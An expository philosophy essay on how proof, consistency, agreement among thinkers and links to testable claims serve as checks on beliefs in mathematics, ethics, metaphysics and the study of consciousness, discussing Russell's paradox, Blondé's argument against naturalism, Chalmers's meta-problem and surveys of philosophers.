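Anyone with the right training can check the steps of a mathematical proof. Checking them shows whether the theorem follows from the axioms, the claims mathematicians start from, but not whether the axioms are true.

In Euclid's geometry, the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, two lines that leave the North Pole at right angles to each other and run down to the equator form a triangle with it whose angles add up to 270 degrees. Proofs about flat and curved surfaces are equally valid, and physicists have to measure which geometry fits the space we live in. But no measurement could settle the disputed axioms about infinite sets. One question is whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all decimal numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory,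 if consistent, neither prove nor disprove that such a set exists.

Mathematicians can discover that an axiom is false without any observation counting against it. The logician Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on a principle that implied the seemingly obvious claim that for every property there is a set of all the things that have it. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Because of this contradiction, Frege had to accept that his principle was wrong.

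Contradictions are less useful in ethics, because moral principles are rarely so precise. If someone believes that lying is always wrong and that we must always protect the innocent, her principles contradict each other when a murderer asks where her friend is hiding. She can make an exception to either principle, and the contradiction doesn't show her which.

Some philosophers hold that different consistent axioms about sets are each true of a different mathematical universe. If so, people need only avoid contradictions for their beliefs about sets to be true of some universe. Clarke-Doane has pointed out that a similar view of ethics would not solve the practical problem. Even if two moral systems were each true of their own kind of "ought", a person deciding whether to break a promise would still have to choose which one to follow.

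### The belief that only natural things exist

Plantinga originally argued that evolution would make all human beliefs untrustworthy if there were no God. Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, proposes a narrower version, which grants that beliefs are often reliable if people can test them by observation. He takes naturalism to be the view that only natural things exist, meaning things the empirical sciences could reveal. He calls a belief metaphysical if it is about whether some class of non-natural things exists.

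1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, metaphysical beliefs are unreliable.
2. Believing in naturalism together with evolution is a metaphysical belief.
3. So if both are true, the belief that they are is unreliable, and the combination is self-defeating.

Blondé explains the difference between the two kinds of belief by how people judge each other. Our ancestors increasingly chose leaders and partners for their intelligence, and an obvious way to assess it was to check whether what someone said was true. A man who mistook a tiger's appearance for the start of a race would soon look foolish, because others could see that there was no race. Nobody could check his claims about gods or life after death this way, so there was no similar pressure to be right about them.

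This explanation makes it plausible that selection did not directly favour true metaphysical beliefs. But selection did not directly favour true beliefs about written notes either, so step 1 also requires that nothing else can make metaphysical beliefs reliable. A naturalist can point to some support from observation. People once attributed lightning and epidemics to gods, and scientists found natural causes for both. Because scientists could have failed, each success is some evidence that the next mystery also has a natural explanation. These successes are very little evidence against a supernatural being who never affects anything we can observe, so Blondé's argument is a good reason not to be certain that naturalism is true without exception.

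The argument that naturalism defeats itself is not a reason to believe in the supernatural. Blondé himself notes that a belief can defeat itself and still be reasonable, as when John concludes that he is not smart. Someone who gives up naturalism can suspend judgement and still believe in evolution. If she instead concludes that a supernatural being made human reason reliable, she has adopted another metaphysical belief that she cannot test.

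The argument also casts no doubt on most of science. Golemon and Graber (2021) argue in *On the Difficulty of the Evolutionary Debunking of Scientific Realism* that any evolutionary argument against naturalism faces a dilemma. If it casts doubt on too many beliefs, it is implausible as a claim about evolution, and if it casts doubt on too few, it does not threaten scientific realism. Blondé avoids the first problem but not the second, since a physicist could accept everything he says and still believe in Neptune and electrons.

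### Why consciousness seems hard to explain

The philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why brain activity comes with subjective experience, such as the way pain feels. In 2018, he drew attention to what he calls the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. The meta-problem may be easier to solve, because saying that consciousness is puzzling is a physical behavior, and scientists should be able to trace its cause in the brain.

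One possible explanation is that a brain has to keep track of its own states but has no use for information about individual neurons. To pick ripe fruit, it only needs to register red as a simple quality that differs from green. To someone with a brain like this, red would seem simple and unlike anything physical. She would wonder how neurons could ever produce it, whether or not her experience really had any special quality.

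Chalmers sets out a debunking argument based on this possibility.

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Illusionists, such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, welcome this kind of reasoning. They accept that people see red and have pains that make them wince and look for relief, but deny that these states have the private, indescribable qualities that make consciousness seem so hard to explain. They think the brain misrepresents its own activity. On this view, a solution to the meta-problem would leave no hard problem to solve. Koon, who follows Dennett, suggests that morality is a similar illusion.

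Realists about consciousness can reject step 1. If pain is a process in the brain, an explanation that mentions only neurons may mention pain under another name. A physicist could explain a bruised thumb by describing the motion of iron atoms, without using the word "hammer", and the hammer would still be the cause.

They can also reject step 2. Chalmers, a realist, thinks people are directly aware of their experiences and can be more certain that they sometimes feel pain than of any argument that they don't. An illusionist will say this resembles Alex's insistence that he can see the geese. The comparison is not quite fair, because there can seem to be geese when there are none, but it is much harder to understand how someone could seem to themselves to be in agony while feeling nothing. The illusionist can answer that a brain that misrepresented its own states would also find this hard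 to understand.

Neuroscience could show in detail why people make these judgements, which would be real progress on step 1. It is hard to see what experiment could settle step 2, because people would judge whether the explanation had left anything out by using introspection, whose reliability is in doubt.

### The checks that remain

The four subjects differ in how many other ways people have to find their mistakes.

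| Subject | Proof | Consistency | Agreement among independent thinkers | Links to testable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and mathematics | Yes, from accepted axioms | Has exposed false axioms | Very strong on theorems, weaker on some axioms | Strong for counting, weak for infinite sets |
| Ethics | Only from disputed premises | Exposes conflicts, but not which belief to give up | Strong on a few modest claims | Through factual assumptions |
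| Metaphysics | Only from disputed premises | Rules out some theories | Weak | Only if a claim has observable consequences |
| Consciousness | Only from disputed premises | Rules out some theories | Divided on whether there is a hard problem | Strong for what people say about experience, disputed for experience itself |

Agreement is good evidence only if people would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Koon imagines an alien species whose members all feel that they must not enter certain regions of their planet. Human scientists conclude that these regions were once radioactive and that, because the radiation damaged the DNA in the aliens' eggs and sperm, selection favoured those who kept away. The aliens still feel the obligation even though the radioactivity has gone. Their agreement is no evidence that entering is wrong, because they would all feel this way whether or not it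 was. Human agreement that we should care for our own children may be similar.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore look for agreement on a principle that selection would not favour, and find support for universal benevolence in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp objects that these traditions mostly teach benevolence as part of particular roles or relationships, which is far from complete impartiality, and that most also approve of some self-love. By contrast, when Newton and Leibniz developed calculus separately, other mathematicians could see that the two methods gave the same answers.

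Professional philosophers disagree a great deal. In a 2020 survey by Chalmers and David Bourget, between 31 and 37 percent of respondents favoured each of the three main approaches to ethics, which focus on consequences, duties and character. If these approaches are incompatible, at most 37 percent favoured the right one. About 62 percent thought there was a hard problem of consciousness, and 30 percent thought there was not. The respondents are intelligent and have spent years on such questions, so intelligence and training do not seem enough to make people reliable about them. Crisp thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when they recognise that their opponents are as well informed and capable as they are.

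They may not have to do so about everything. Crisp asks us to imagine two actions that involve the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is more reason to choose that one. This modest claim leaves most moral questions open, but people with very different theories can accept it.

Moral beliefs also often depend on factual ones. Opponents of votes for women used to argue that women were incapable of judging political questions, which anyone can test by observing what women do. The evidence refuted this premise, so people who had relied on it had a reason to change their minds. But the evidence could not show that the ability to judge political questions has anything to do with the right to vote. That is a moral belief, and people could not test it in the same way.
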